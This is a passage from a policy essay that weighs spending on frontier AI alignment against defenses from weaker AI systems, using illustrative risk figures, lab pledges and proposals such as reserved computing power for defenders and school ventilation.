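| 20% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

Halving the larger risk always helps more than halving the smaller one, by half the difference between them. People who think weaker systems add only 2% risk will therefore want to work on the frontier, unlike those who think they add 20%. Much of the disagreement about resources is over how much risk weaker systems add, which nobody has measured.

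But the two halvings may cost very different amounts. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on frontier safety and $100 million on protection from weaker systems, and each doubling of spending in an area cuts that area's risk by a fifth. Another $100 million would raise frontier spending by 10% and cut *a* by about 3%, from 10% to 9.7%. The same amount would double spending on protection from weaker systems and cut *b* by 20%.

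| Risk from weaker systems (*b*) | Fall in total risk if the frontier gets the $100 million | Fall if protection from weaker systems gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.30 percentage points | 0.36 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.24 percentage points | 3.6 percentage points |

So the next $100 million can be better spent on the neglected weaker systems even when their risk is five times smaller. But they shouldn't get all the money. With risks of 10% and 2%, the next dollar does equal good in either place when the frontier receives about 5.4 times as much as weaker systems. If doubling the spending on weaker systems cut their risk by only a tenth, the fall in the top row would be 0.18 percentage points, and the frontier would be the better choice.

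Aligned frontier models would also help contain weaker ones, so optimists will object that the example treats the two risks as separate. But the example already includes part of that help, because *b* is the risk that remains if frontier models stay aligned. Frontier work adds an extra benefit only if it lowers *b* further, for example by making models trustworthy enough to defend a power grid with little supervision.

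If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, frontier work that halves *a* would also have to cut *b* by about 26% to match the benefit of halving *b* directly. That is plausible for hacking, where a better model can find and write fixes, but much less so for biology, where the slowest steps are manufacturing and construction.

### Money, people and computing power

Published spending figures are too incomplete to replace the invented ones. The leading laboratories don't publish budgets that separate alignment from other research, and much of the spending that would protect people from weaker systems comes from ordinary budgets for hospitals, software maintenance and public health.

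Announcements can reveal little about where safety resources go, as two pledges by OpenAI show. In July 2023 the company pledged that over four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to align AI systems much smarter than people, but it broke up the team responsible less than a year later. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience", which is close to what Toner wants. It didn't say how much would go to each. A yearly statement of the money, staff and computing power spent on each kind of safety work would be more useful than either pledge.

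The case for moving current alignment staff is weak, because a researcher who studies deception in frontier models would probably do little good in mask production. New donations and government budgets are easier to direct, and they can pay for engineers, laboratory trials and equipment that no AI company is likely to fund.

Some protection from weaker systems can come only from the leading laboratories. They can report dangerous abilities early, give defenders access before release, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, and make their models harder to distil. They can also study which kinds of tamper resistance survive in open models. Anthropic has worked with the research company AE Studio on modular training, which Amodei thinks may be a promising way to make open models safer. This work costs little compared with training a frontier model, and it lowers *b* even though frontier laboratories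 do it.

Computing power is most useful to defenders in the months after a new ability appears in the most capable models, when attackers don't yet have it. A laboratory could reserve part of its capacity for defenders during that period, then return most of it to ordinary customers. Hospitals and volunteer programmers would need free access, and probably people to help them use it.

Governments should start with the defenses that take longest to put in place. Installing new ventilation in schools takes years, so the work has to begin before a model can design a dangerous virus, whereas a software company can wait for a frontier model to find a flaw and still repair it within weeks. Better ventilation would also reduce ordinary flu, so the money would do some good even if nobody ever made such a virus.
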